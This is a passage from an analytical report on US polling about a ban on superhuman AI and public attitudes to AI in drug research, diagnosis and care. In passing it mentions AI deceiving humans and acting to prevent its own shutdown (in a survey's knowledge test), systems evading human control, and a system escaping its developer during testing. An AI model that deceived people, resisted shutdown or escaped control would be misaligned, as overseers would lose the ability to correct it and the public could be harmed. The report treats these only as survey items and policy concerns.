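If a poll offers no option to stop, people who want a ban have to choose something else. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that gave registered voters two options. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The eight in ten could include anyone from a supporter of light regulation to someone who wants no superhuman AI ever. Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for standards can both cite this figure,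 but it is weak evidence for either position.

### A more neutral question about a pause

Pollsters can also change the result by presenting a proposal differently, without adding an alternative. In spring 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, YouGov asked Americans about a pause in three ways. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and opposition from 19% to 23%. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, then asked a more neutral version of the question for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

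Elsey and Moss changed YouGov's wording in two ways to give respondents fewer hints about which answer the pollster wanted. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter, and Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had. They also added a short statement of the opposing view, which they attributed to other technology leaders.

Rethink Priorities found support 7 to 10 points lower than YouGov did, but its neutral wording may not explain all of the difference. One of YouGov's three versions also included a short argument against the pause, and support there was still 60%. The samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, an online pool of volunteers, and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to the US population. Elsey and Moss say only that their framing "may" explain the lower support.

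Even if neutral wording explains the whole difference, its effect was much smaller than the effect of offering standards as an alternative in 2026. The comparison is rough because the 2023 proposal was a voluntary pause and the 2026 proposal was a legal ban. But it suggests that pollsters measuring support for a ban should pay more attention to which alternatives they offer than to how neutrally they word the question.

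Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices, and 70% said yes. That is 19 points more than supported the pause, although respondents did not have to choose between the two. Support for regulation is usually higher than support for a pause, but both vary between surveys. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question about regulation three months earlier and found only 55% in favour, with 41% opposed.

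Rethink Priorities concluded that there might be "little mass appeal" for stances more extreme than the public's level of concern at the time. That was a reasonable inference in 2023, when 72% of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives and 48% expected more good than harm from it. Americans have since become much more worried, but so far they still prefer regulation to prohibition.

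### Rating proposals one at a time

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey also rated two models of regulation, each on its own. Rules like those for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment, had about as much support as slow, heavily regulated development (73%). Bryson Gillette ranks software-style regulation third overall, between the pharmaceutical model and the immediate pause (64%).

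Support for each of these models must have overlapped with support for the pause, as support for heavy regulation did. But the three policies would work very differently. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator accepts the evidence for it, most software can be sold without anyone's permission, and a pause would stop development altogether. If a respondent supports all three, their answers reveal little about which kind of control they want.

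The ranking shows which proposals people find easiest to support. The pause did not come first in any group that Bryson Gillette lists. It came second among people in households earning under $50,000, people who know little about AI and people who have never used it, and third among women and people without a degree. It did not make the top three among men, graduates or daily users of AI. The AI Policy Institute found a similar divide by education, with non-graduates about twice as likely as graduates to choose the ban over standards.

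The survey's question about superhuman AI did make respondents choose among alternatives, and 64% chose "never" or "only once it is safe". But neither of the answers in favour of going ahead included strict rules. The AI Policy Institute's question offering a ban or no regulation also left out strict rules, and its results were almost the same. The 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill also came from a question that offered no rival bill. The 64% and 68% majorities might each shrink if voters could choose binding standards instead.

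### Second choice, or the same policy under another name?

The most straightforward reading of these results is that voters' first choice is binding safety rules and their second is a ban. The AI Policy Institute takes this view, writing that support for the ban over no regulation looks like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The 29% or more who ranked standards first and the ban second fit this reading, as do the Quinnipiac respondents who feared for human survival but still did not want companies to stop. If this reading is right, campaigners can cite majority support for a ban only while Congress offers nothing else, and a serious bill on safety standards would remove most of that support.

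A supporter of a ban can reply that the standards in the survey would themselves prohibit superhuman AI, at least for now. The argument goes like this:

1. Under the standards option, the law would require guardrails that prevent advanced models from evading human control.
2. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a system smarter than its operators. The AI Policy Institute's own report notes that researchers have long treated even reliable shutdown as an open problem.
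3. A company that cannot meet a legal requirement may not lawfully go ahead.
4. So the standards would forbid superhuman AI until somebody solved the problem, which is a conditional ban.

On this reading, respondents were choosing between two versions of one policy. The 66% and the 21% of respondents would agree about superhuman AI and disagree only about systems somewhat stronger than today's. Both groups would accept the rule that 82% wanted, which is that companies demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI.

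Other results give this reading some support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in July that 89% of 1,690 adults wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have authority to block a risky system, so at least 69% must have supported both. A regulator with that authority could keep a superhuman system off the market until its developer showed that it was safe. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68% preferred a formal safety review before release over leaving companies to test their own models. The survey question compared this review to the one for new drugs.

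The weak point is step 3. In everyday speech, a guardrail is something companies add to a product they are already building, and the standards option describes companies as developing these systems. Many voters probably imagined better filters and more testing while development continued. A legislature could also write the standard so that building superhuman AI is legal if a company takes reasonable precautions, even if nobody can guarantee that they will work.

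Review before release is also weaker than a rule against building. If a superhuman system could escape its developer's control during testing, as supporters of a ban fear, a regulator might block its release too late. The 82% did agree to a condition on building, but the statement they agreed to was about what companies should do and did not mention a law or anyone to judge the evidence. Agree/disagree questions also tend to inflate agreement.

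The first reading is clearly the better one for the broad ban that the institute tested, because voters were offered both options and chose standards by three to one. It is still unclear how many would prefer standards to a ban limited to superhuman AI, or even whether they would see a difference.

### Questions that would tell the two readings apart

The two readings make different predictions about what voters would want if a company failed to meet the standard. A pollster could ask directly: "Suppose a company cannot show that an AI system smarter than humans would stay under human control. What should the law do?" The answers might be:

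- Forbid the company to build the system until it can show this.
- Let the company build and test the system, but forbid its release.
- Let the company build and release the system with the best safety measures available.
- Leave the decision to the company.

If most voters who say "standards" chose the first answer, that would mean they want a conditional ban. If most chose the third, it would mean they want regulated development, with a ban as their second choice. If most chose the second, they would be in between, supporting a ban on release but not on research.

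The word "ban" may also put people off, whatever the policy. A pollster could test this by describing the same rule to everyone, such as that no company may build smarter-than-human AI until an independent regulator confirms that the company can control it. The poll would call the rule a "ban" for a random half of the sample and a "safety standard" for the other half. Any difference in support beyond sampling error would come from the name.

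Finally, the AI Policy Institute could again ask voters to choose between a ban and standards, but limit the ban to AI smarter than humans and name the same dangers in both options. If support for the ban rose well above 21%, that would mean many voters had rejected the original ban because of its scope. This would matter for medicine because a ban on everything more powerful than today's systems would need a much larger medical exemption than a ban on superhuman AI alone.

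## What polls find on AI in drug research, diagnosis and care

Premise 2, that most voters favour medical AI, is true only for some uses. Most Americans accept AI in drug research and in reading scans alongside a doctor. Most are uncomfortable with AI for diagnosis and treatment, and few would want a chatbot for mental health support. The public is about evenly split on AI in health care as a whole.

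These findings generally come from better samples than the polls on a ban. Many are from the Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions and uses a probability panel. Only about 3% of the people Pew selects end up answering a given survey, though, so its results still depend on weighting. The surveys covered adults in general, not only voters.

### Developing new medicines

In June 2025 Pew asked half of its 5,023 respondents how much of a role AI should play in various areas of life, including developing new medicines. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of them wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing medicines. In the detailed results, 31% wanted a big role, 35% a small role and 18% no role at all, while 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel W173*, 2025).

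The 66% who wanted AI to have "at least a small role" could include people who would let it only sort laboratory data as well as people who would let it run a research programme. Just over half of respondents (53%) wanted a small role or none.

Acceptance of AI was also no higher for drug research than for other work with large amounts of data. In the same survey, 74% accepted AI in weather forecasting, and 70% accepted it in searching for financial crimes. Americans seem fairly relaxed about AI doing analysis of any kind, and the prospect of new drugs does not visibly increase their acceptance.

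Kennedy and colleagues found that 85% of people with a postgraduate degree wanted AI to have a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of people with a high school education or less. The gap between these groups was almost as wide for weather forecasts (88% and 62%), so it probably reflects attitudes to AI more than attitudes to medicine.

Many people have barely thought about AI in medicine. In December 2022, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 adults on the subject (*American Trends Panel Wave 119*). Pew asked half of them about AI that predicts the structure of proteins, which can help researchers develop treatments. Of that half, 79% had heard nothing about it. A third called it a major advance for medical research, 16% called it a minor one, 3% said it was no advance, and 47% were not sure.

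Few people bring up medicine unprompted, either. In 2025 a quarter of adults rated AI's benefits for society as high, and Pew asked some of them to explain why in their own words. Of those asked, 13% mentioned improvements to health, medicine and science, or about 3% of all adults. Efficiency came up three times as often. Pew did not ask this of people who rated the benefits lower, who might also have mentioned medicine. Still, 3% is far below the 83% who called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI when a survey suggested it.

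### Reading scans

The largest majority for any medical use of AI comes from a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, in which interviewers reached 1,397 adults by calling random phone numbers. Asked to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still preferred to rely on AI and a human together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

84% would want AI to take part in reading their scans, and 95% would want a human to. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI. That may be part of it, but someone who trusts AI a good deal could also reasonably want both. Respondents were asked to assume that the tool was better than a human, not that it was better than the two together, and a second reader may catch different mistakes. The combination was also the middle option of three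 and the easiest to defend, so the 81% who chose it probably include people without strong feelings.

Support for the combination was high in every group Quinnipiac lists. It was lowest among the oldest generation (71%) and in households earning under $50,000 (72%). In those households, 20% wanted to rely on a human alone.

Pew had found a smaller majority for a similar use in 2022, when 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening and 34% said they would not. More than half (55%) thought AI would make such diagnoses more accurate, and 13% thought it would make them less accurate. Pew had first explained that the software learns from large numbers of images of skin with and without cancer, and 77% had never heard of it. Most of the 65% were therefore reacting to a two-line description, and it may matter that it described a narrow medical tool with an obvious purpose.

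### Diagnosis and treatment

Support is much lower when the AI does more of the doctor's job. In the 2022 survey, Pew asked people how they would feel if their own provider "relied on AI" for tasks such as diagnosing an illness or recommending a treatment. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable, including 23% who would be very uncomfortable, and 39% said they would be comfortable, including 7% who would be very comfortable.

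Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on the subject again in June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. A YouGov poll of 2,500 adults for CBS News in March 2026 found something similar. According to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, people were comfortable with AI doing dull or impersonal jobs such as proofreading, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, preparing their taxes or driving taxis.

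This discomfort doesn't seem to come mainly from a belief that AI gets things wrong. In 2022, Pew found that 40% expected AI to reduce health care providers' mistakes, while 27% expected it to increase them. For health outcomes, 38% expected AI to make them better and 33% worse. The clearest worry was about the personal relationship between patients and providers, which 57% thought AI would make worse and 13% better. That worry has lasted, and the online version of *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) gives the latest figures as 47% worse and 10% better.

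Two other results from 2022 show that people can think highly of a medical technology without wanting it used in their own care. Pew asked half its sample about AI for skin cancer detection and the other half about robots that perform parts of surgery on their own. In each half, 45% called the technology a major advance, but 65% wanted AI used in their own screening and 39% wanted a robot to take part in their own operation.

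In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people to imagine that a doctor had given them a promising treatment and that they later learned AI had recommended it. Learning this would make 45% feel worse about what the doctor had told them and 13% feel better, while 41% would feel no different. Nearly half would therefore feel worse about AI advice even though a doctor had heard their symptoms and passed it on.

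### How a doctor's check and a choice affect support

The British polling company Public First tested these conditions directly in a US poll. As Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, report, only 37% supported using AI to diagnose patients when first asked, and 73% worried about incorrect diagnoses. The pollsters then described some safeguards:

- If a human doctor double-checked the diagnosis, 70% would support it.
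- If people could choose whether to use the system, 61% would support it.
- If patients had to use it, two-thirds would be opposed.

A doctor's check added 33 points, and a choice added 24. These gains are probably somewhat too large, because each safeguard addressed a worry that respondents had just expressed, and people tend to approve of a single reasonable proposal. The report also has a foreword by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who wants the United States to lead the world in adopting AI. But Quinnipiac's question about scans supports the same conclusion without prompting respondents to change their minds.

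Reporting on Pew's 2026 work, Yam and colleagues write that Americans are generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks but largely don't want it to operate without human oversight. People were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides on insurance claims. In November, Thompson (2026) reported in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that most Americans in another survey were comfortable with AI being used to inform decisions about their care as long as human oversight remained.

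The condition that patients have a choice is harder to meet, because many don't think they have one. In the June 2026 survey, 53% said they had little or no say over whether a health care provider used AI in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 63% wanted more say and 21% were comfortable with the amount they had. Nearly half (46%) did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Someone who supports AI diagnosis only if patients can refuse it may well be unhappy with how hospitals currently use medical AI.

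Most people also want to know when providers use AI. In the same survey, 81% said a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans, the same share as for a diagnosis, and 56% said so for scheduling an appointment. Most of the same public accepts AI in reading scans, so wanting to be told is not opposition, but it does suggest that people don't regard AI in medicine as routine equipment.

### Health advice from chatbots

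There is good evidence on how many people use chatbots for health advice, but much less on whether the public approves. In June 2026, 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

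Other surveys give lower figures. Quinnipiac found in March that 20% had used AI for medical advice. Another Pew poll found that 22% got health information from chatbots, according to *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center. The 34% in the other Pew survey is probably higher mostly because that survey asked about eight specific reasons, which would remind people of occasions they might not think of as seeking medical advice.

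According to a summary by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 51% of surveyed adults had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. If only a third of adults use chatbots for any health purpose, that figure can hardly apply to all adults and more likely describes people who already use AI.

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful. Those who found it at least very helpful make up about 16% of all adults. Users are likely to give favorable ratings, since people who got bad advice may have stopped asking. Even among adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, 21% use chatbots for health.

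Opinion on chatbots for mental health support is much more negative. In the same survey, 36% said that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for support with depression, and 17% said they do more to help. The split was 39% to 19% for loneliness and 29% to 22% for stress. Roughly three in ten were unsure each time.

Younger adults follow the same pattern, although they are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. About half of adults under 30 said chatbots do more harm than good to lonely people. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group that leaned positive on any of the three.

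### Support since 2022

Support for AI in health care has probably fallen in recent years, though by how much is uncertain. Pew found that 39% of people were comfortable with it in 2022 and 30% in 2026, while 60% were uncomfortable both times. The share who gave neither answer rose from 1% to about 10%. The 2022 question offered no "not sure" option, so some people without an opinion presumably chose "somewhat comfortable", which would exaggerate the drop. Among people who gave either answer, comfort fell from 39% to 33%.

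The survey for Ohio State's medical center gives clearer evidence of change because it repeated a question. SSRS, which ran it, found in January 2026 that 42% of 1,007 adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed that AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. With two random samples of about 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of much more than 4 points. Weighting would raise that figure somewhat, but probably not to 10 points.

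Angus Reid Forum USA's market-research study *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* also found that trust in AI in health care fell from 52% in 2024 to 44% in 2026. It is weaker evidence because it found that only 14% use AI for health, far below Pew's figure, which suggests an unusual sample or a narrow question.

Attitudes were more favorable in 2024. In that year's Ohio State survey, 75% of respondents thought AI could help reduce human error and 70% would be comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment (Thompson, 2024, *Americans Have Mixed Feelings About AI in Health Care, Poll Finds*). Still, 56% found AI in health care a little scary.

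Support fell while use was rising. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot in August 2024, and that by June 2026, 51% said they used one at least sometimes. People may have learned about AI's errors by using it, or their opinion of AI in general may have worsened and reduced their support for its use in medicine. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, a change about as large as Ohio State's. The second explanation seems more likely, because Pew also found that young adults, who know AI best from daily use but worry most about its effect on jobs, have become more pessimistic about its effect on patients since 2022.

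Medicine remains one of the areas where people think best of AI. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care and 45% expected more harm than good, a difference within the 3.3-point margin of error. For education, 27% expected more good and 64% more harm. A 2024 Pew survey found a similar contrast, according to the technology news site The Next Web. In that survey, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, but only 17% expected a positive effect on the country as a whole.

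The Quinnipiac poll found a tie overall, but groups differed widely. Men expected more good than harm from AI in health care by 51% to 36%, while women expected more harm by 53% to 35%. In households earning over $200,000, 66% expected more good, compared with 34% in those earning under $50,000. Republicans were almost evenly divided, and Democrats leaned towards expecting more harm.

### Which uses have majority support

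The table puts the uses in order of support:

| Use of AI | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scans together with a human | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 81% prefer this, even if AI is more accurate |
| Diagnosis, if a doctor double-checks it | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | 70% support |
| Developing new medicines | Pew Research Center, 2025 | 66% want at least a small role, 18% none |
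| Screening one's own skin for cancer | Pew Research Center, 2022 | 65% want it, 34% do not |
| Diagnosis, if patients have a choice | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | 61% support |
| Providing mental health support to people | Kennedy and colleagues, 2025 | 46% want at least a small role, 36% none |
| Robots performing parts of one's own surgery | Pew Research Center, 2022 | 39% want it, 59% do not |
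| Diagnosis, with no condition | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | 37% support |
| Helping to decide one's own dose of pain medication | Pew Research Center, 2022 | 31% want it, 66% do not |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Yam and colleagues, 2026 | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable |
| A chatbot for one's own mental health | Pew Research Center, 2022 | 20% want it, 79% do not |

The order is rough because the questions differ, and accepting a small role for AI somewhere in society is easier than wanting it in one's own treatment. Mental health support ranks near the middle when people are asked about a role in society and at the bottom when they are asked about their own treatment. The four rows from 2022 are the most comparable, because Pew asked each time whether people would want the technology for themselves. Support in those rows ranged from 65% for software that examines images to 20% for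 a chatbot that, as Pew explained, responds without any human involvement.

The wording had some influence even among these four. Pew told respondents that the pain medication software was designed to limit abuse, which may have made them picture a machine refusing them painkillers after surgery. But across pollsters and years, majorities generally accept AI that analyses data or gives a doctor a second opinion, and resist AI that makes the decision or takes the doctor's place.

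Even for the popular uses, "openness, on condition that a human stays in charge" is therefore a fairer summary than "strong support". Only 31% want AI to play a big role in developing medicines, and only 17% would definitely want it in their own skin cancer screening. The rest of each majority chose the milder answer. Journalists can reasonably describe the same data in opposite ways. The headline on Pew's October 2026 report calls Americans open to AI in health care, while CBS News headlined its story about the findings *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*.

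### Why openness is different from wanting an exemption

None of these surveys included a question on whether a law against superhuman AI should exempt medicine. Some of the 66% who want AI to have a role in drug research may not want such an exemption. Some may think today's tools are good enough and be willing to forgo stronger ones. Others may want much better tools but fear that companies would use a medical exemption to go on building whatever they liked.

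Answers about comfort can also understate how much people would allow. In a 2022 Pew survey, 79% said they would not want to use a mental health chatbot, but only 28% said that such chatbots should not be available to anyone. Another 46% would limit them to people who were also seeing a human therapist, and 23% would set no such limit. In total, 69% would allow the chatbots, though only 20% would want to use one. If people think about other medical uses the same way, many of the 60% who are uncomfortable with AI diagnosis would not want to outlaw it.

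The conditions that people attach to medical AI are mostly rules about how doctors use it. Lawmakers could require a doctor to check every AI diagnosis, or give patients a right to refuse one, without deciding which systems companies may build. A medical exemption from a ban would affect what companies may build. The most popular use, reading scans with a doctor, would hardly need an exemption, since a narrow tool can do it. An exemption would matter more for a powerful general system that could diagnose and treat patients by itself, the kind of medical AI that makes most Americans uncomfortable.

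There is also some evidence that people would accept slower progress in medicine. In 2022, Pew asked people whether they worried more that health care providers would adopt AI too fast, before fully understanding the risks to patients, or too slowly, missing chances to improve patients' health. Three-quarters said too fast, and 23% said too slowly.

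## Whether the same people want both

Whether the same people hold both views (premise 3) depends on the medical use. It can't be true for AI that diagnoses and treats patients, because only 30% of Americans are comfortable with that. If the polls describe the same public, nearly half of adults must hold both views for AI that helps read scans, and probably more do. For AI in drug research, the share could be anywhere from 30% to a clear majority.

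### How far two majorities must overlap

If a share *a* of a population holds one view and a share *b* holds another, the rule given earlier puts the share holding both between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). A share 1 − a lacks the first view and a share 1 − b lacks the second, so at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) lack at least one view, and at least a + b − 1 hold both. When the two shares add up to less than 1, there may be no overlap.

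If 64% of people would hold back superhuman AI and, as Pew found, 66% want AI to have some role in developing medicines, then between 30% (64 + 66 − 100) and 64% hold both views. A majority is certain to hold both only if the two percentages add up to more than 150, so more than 86% would have to favor medical AI.

It also helps to know what the overlap would be if the two views had nothing to do with each other. In that case the shares multiply, and 0.64 × 0.66 gives 42%. The table applies all three calculations to several pairs of results:

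| View on restricting AI | View on medical AI | Same survey? | Minimum | If unrelated | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back expert-level AI (57%) | Curing diseases is a good reason to develop it (83%) | Yes | 40% | 47% | 57% |
| Hold back superhuman AI (64%) | Ending disease, aging and death is a good reason to develop it (58%) | Yes | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| Hold back superhuman AI (64%) | AI should help to read one's own scans (84%) | No | 48% | 54% | 64% |
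| Hold back superhuman AI (64%) | AI should have a role in developing medicines (66%) | No | 30% | 42% | 64% |
| Hold back superhuman AI (64%) | Comfortable with AI for diagnosis and treatment (30%) | No | 0% | 19% | 30% |

The last three rows combine different surveys, so their limits hold only if both samples represent the same public. If one pollster missed people who are wary of technology, the sum of the two shares would be wrong. Even with unbiased samples, chance could move the 30% minimum by about 3 points either way.

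Pew did its fieldwork in June 2025, about four months before Bryson Gillette, so opinion may have changed between the two surveys. If opposition is 58%, as in the later survey that Mousicos reported, the minimum overlap for drug research drops to 24%.

### Cures as a reason to build advanced AI

The first two rows avoid the problem of different samples, because the same 2,000 adults answered both questions. Bryson Gillette gave them lists of possible benefits and risks and asked how good a reason each was to develop the technology or not to develop it. The answers ran from "very good" to "very bad". These are the shares who called a reason good:

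| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefit | Curing diseases, 83% | Ending disease, aging and death, 58% |
| Highest-rated other benefit | Education and health care regardless of location or income, 75% | Solving all major scientific challenges, 67% |
| Lowest-rated benefit | New institutions for cooperation, 57% | Expanding human capabilities and consciousness, 53% |
| Highest-rated risk | Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, 64% | Human extinction and uncontrollable systems, both 66% |
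| Lowest-rated risk | Systems improving without human permission, 59% | Transformation of human society and values, 61% |

Medicine was the most popular reason to build expert-level AI but ranked fourth of six for superhuman AI. The share who called it a bad reason rose from 8% to 22%. The wording also changed, and many people who want a cure for cancer have doubts about abolishing death, so the drop in support can't all be attributed to fear of superhuman AI.

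At least 40% of adults see curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI but don't want anyone to build it now. In total, 57% would hold it back, and only 17% did not call curing diseases a good reason to develop it. Even if that entire 17% were among the 57%, the remaining 40% would hold both views.

These two answers are consistent, because other reasons can outweigh a good one. Although 83% of adults called curing diseases a good reason, only 17% wanted companies to go ahead with expert-level AI. At least 66% therefore saw a good reason but did not want development to proceed on those terms, so the 83% mostly measures the appeal of the benefit rather than support for building the system.

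Both questions were about the same autonomous, general system, and the questionnaire had no option to build it only for medicine. The 40% who gave both answers were therefore not expressing support for a medical exemption. Taken literally, they would turn down, at least for now, a system that they think might cure diseases, so some of them might oppose an exemption too.

Others may expect to get the cures later. Most of the 57% would wait only for proof of safety; they make up 40% of all adults, according to the Future of Life Institute. By the same rule, at least 23% of adults both call curing diseases a good reason and would allow development after such proof. For them, the ban would delay the medical benefits rather than exempt medicine in the meantime.

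The 40% isn't a minimum for the split view, though. A person could reject cures as a reason to build an autonomous general system and still welcome software that spots tumors. That person would fall outside the survey's overlap despite holding the split view in its simplest form.

### The overlap by knowledge of AI

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI and reported both answers for three levels of knowledge. The rule gives very different limits for each:

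| Score on AI capabilities | Curing diseases is a good reason | Hold back expert-level AI | Minimum overlap | Maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (24% of the sample) | 91% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| Moderate (61%) | 83% | 58% | 41% | 58% |
| Low (15%) | 68% | 45% | 13% | 45% |

Most people who scored high certainly gave both answers, while most who scored low certainly did not. The difference is smaller for superhuman AI, where the minimums are 27%, 24% and 4%.

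The test included questions on whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflects awareness of the dangers. High scorers are also older and better educated than low scorers, and both traits could affect their answers regardless of what they know about AI. The results therefore don't establish that people come to hold both views as they learn about AI.

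### Whether support for medical AI goes with opposition to a ban

The real overlap could be larger or smaller than the "if unrelated" column shows. If people who like medical AI tend to be relaxed about AI in general, fewer of them will want a ban, and the overlap will be smaller.

Americans don't seem to divide neatly into AI enthusiasts and worriers. In the 2025 Pew survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of adults rated AI's risks for society as high, 25% rated its benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. So 60% of people who saw high benefits also saw high risks, about the same as the share of all adults who did.

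But wanting a ban goes further than seeing high risks, and the evidence on bans is less favorable to premise 3. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 1,099 US adults to the 2023 AIMS survey. Support for bans on advanced AI had a correlation of −0.38 with trust in AI technologies, where −1 would mean that the two always move in opposite directions. If acceptance of AI in drug research had the same correlation with support for a ban, the expected overlap would fall from 42% to roughly 35%.

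That is probably too pessimistic. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, and someone can distrust all four and still want a computer to search for new antibiotics. But both measures came from agree/disagree questions, so some people's tendency to agree with any statement could hide part of a negative relationship.

People who are wary of one use of AI also seem more likely to be wary of others. In a March 2026 poll, CBS News found that people who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to say the military should not use it for analysis. If the same holds for medicine, people who want to ban superhuman AI will tend to support medical AI less than everyone else does.

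A crosstab from the University of Pennsylvania comes closer to the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* breaks down views on regulation by the effect that people expect AI to have on the country over the next ten years. In early 2026, 65% of all adults said that the government had done too little to regulate AI:

- 43% of those who expected a very positive effect said so
- 47% of those who expected a somewhat positive effect
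- 57% of those who expected good and bad in equal measure
- 79% of those who expected a somewhat negative effect
- 83% of those who expected a very negative effect

People who are optimistic about AI's effect on the country are less likely than pessimists to want more regulation, but nearly half of them do. That share comes from only 84 people, so it could be off by about 11 points. More regulation is also a much milder demand than a ban, and far fewer people are optimistic about AI's effect on the country than about its use in medicine.

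In the same survey, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, and 16% expected a negative one. Medical research drew by far the most optimism of the 13 areas and was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists. Since 65% wanted more regulation, between 22% and 57% of adults must have both wanted it and expected AI to benefit medical research.

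This evidence suggests a modest negative relationship between the two views. If so, the overlap for drug research is probably around 40% or a little less, short of a majority, and the overlap for scans is close to half. A campaigner could fairly object that this counts people who were unsure about AI in drug research as rejecting it. Among people with an opinion, 79% accepted it. Using that figure raises the expected overlap to about 50% if the views are unrelated, so whether premise 3 holds may depend on how one counts undecided people.

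### Who supports each view

Comparing the groups that favor each view gives another, weaker indication. The table sets the share who preferred a ban to no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey against results on medicine from three other pollsters:

| Group | Prefer a ban to no regulation | View on medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 68% | 35% expect more good than harm in health care (Quinnipiac) |
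| Men | 58% | 51% expect more good than harm in health care (Quinnipiac) |
| Aged 65 and over | 74% | 63% expect a positive effect on medical research (Annenberg) |
| Aged 35–49 (ban) or 30–49 (medicine) | 53% | 55% expect a positive effect on medical research (Annenberg) |
| College graduates (ban) or postgraduates (medicine) | 63% | 85% want a role for AI in developing medicines (Pew) |
| Non-graduates (ban) or high school or less (medicine) | 63% | 52% want a role for AI in developing medicines (Pew) |
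| Democrats | 73% | 57% expect a positive effect on medical research (Annenberg) |
| Independents | 60% | 53% expect a positive effect on medical research (Annenberg) |
| Republicans | 56% | 57% expect a positive effect on medical research (Annenberg) |

Women favor a ban more than men do and favor medical AI less. On these figures, at most 35% of women can both prefer a ban to no regulation and expect AI to do more good than harm in health care. Bullock and colleagues also found in 2023 that women supported bans more strongly than men, though the difference was small.

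Age shows the opposite pattern, since the oldest adults are the most likely to want a ban and among the most hopeful about AI in medical research. Among adults under 30, 43% expect AI to help medical research, 20 percentage points fewer than among people over 65. This is perhaps surprising, given how much more young people use AI. Older people have more reason to want new treatments, but they were also the least enthusiastic about AI reading their own scans. They may prefer AI to be used in research rather than in their own care.

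Education hardly affects whether people prefer a ban to no regulation, but it strongly affects whether they accept AI in drug research. If 63% of every educational group prefer a ban, at least 48% of people with postgraduate degrees hold both views, compared with at least 15% of people with a high school education or less. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar pattern for AI in general. Among postgraduates, 33% rated its benefits as high and 61% rated its risks as high. Among people with a high school education or less, 20% and 51% did, partly because more of them were unsure.

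Democrats are 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation, but party has no visible effect on hopes for medical research. The gap on the ban also depends on the question. In the same AI Policy Institute survey, 84% of Democrats, 83% of Republicans and 79% of independents agreed with the condition on smarter-than-human AI.

Party differences also change quickly. In 2023, Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Age comparisons need similar care because Gallup found that young adults in particular became more skeptical of AI in 2026.

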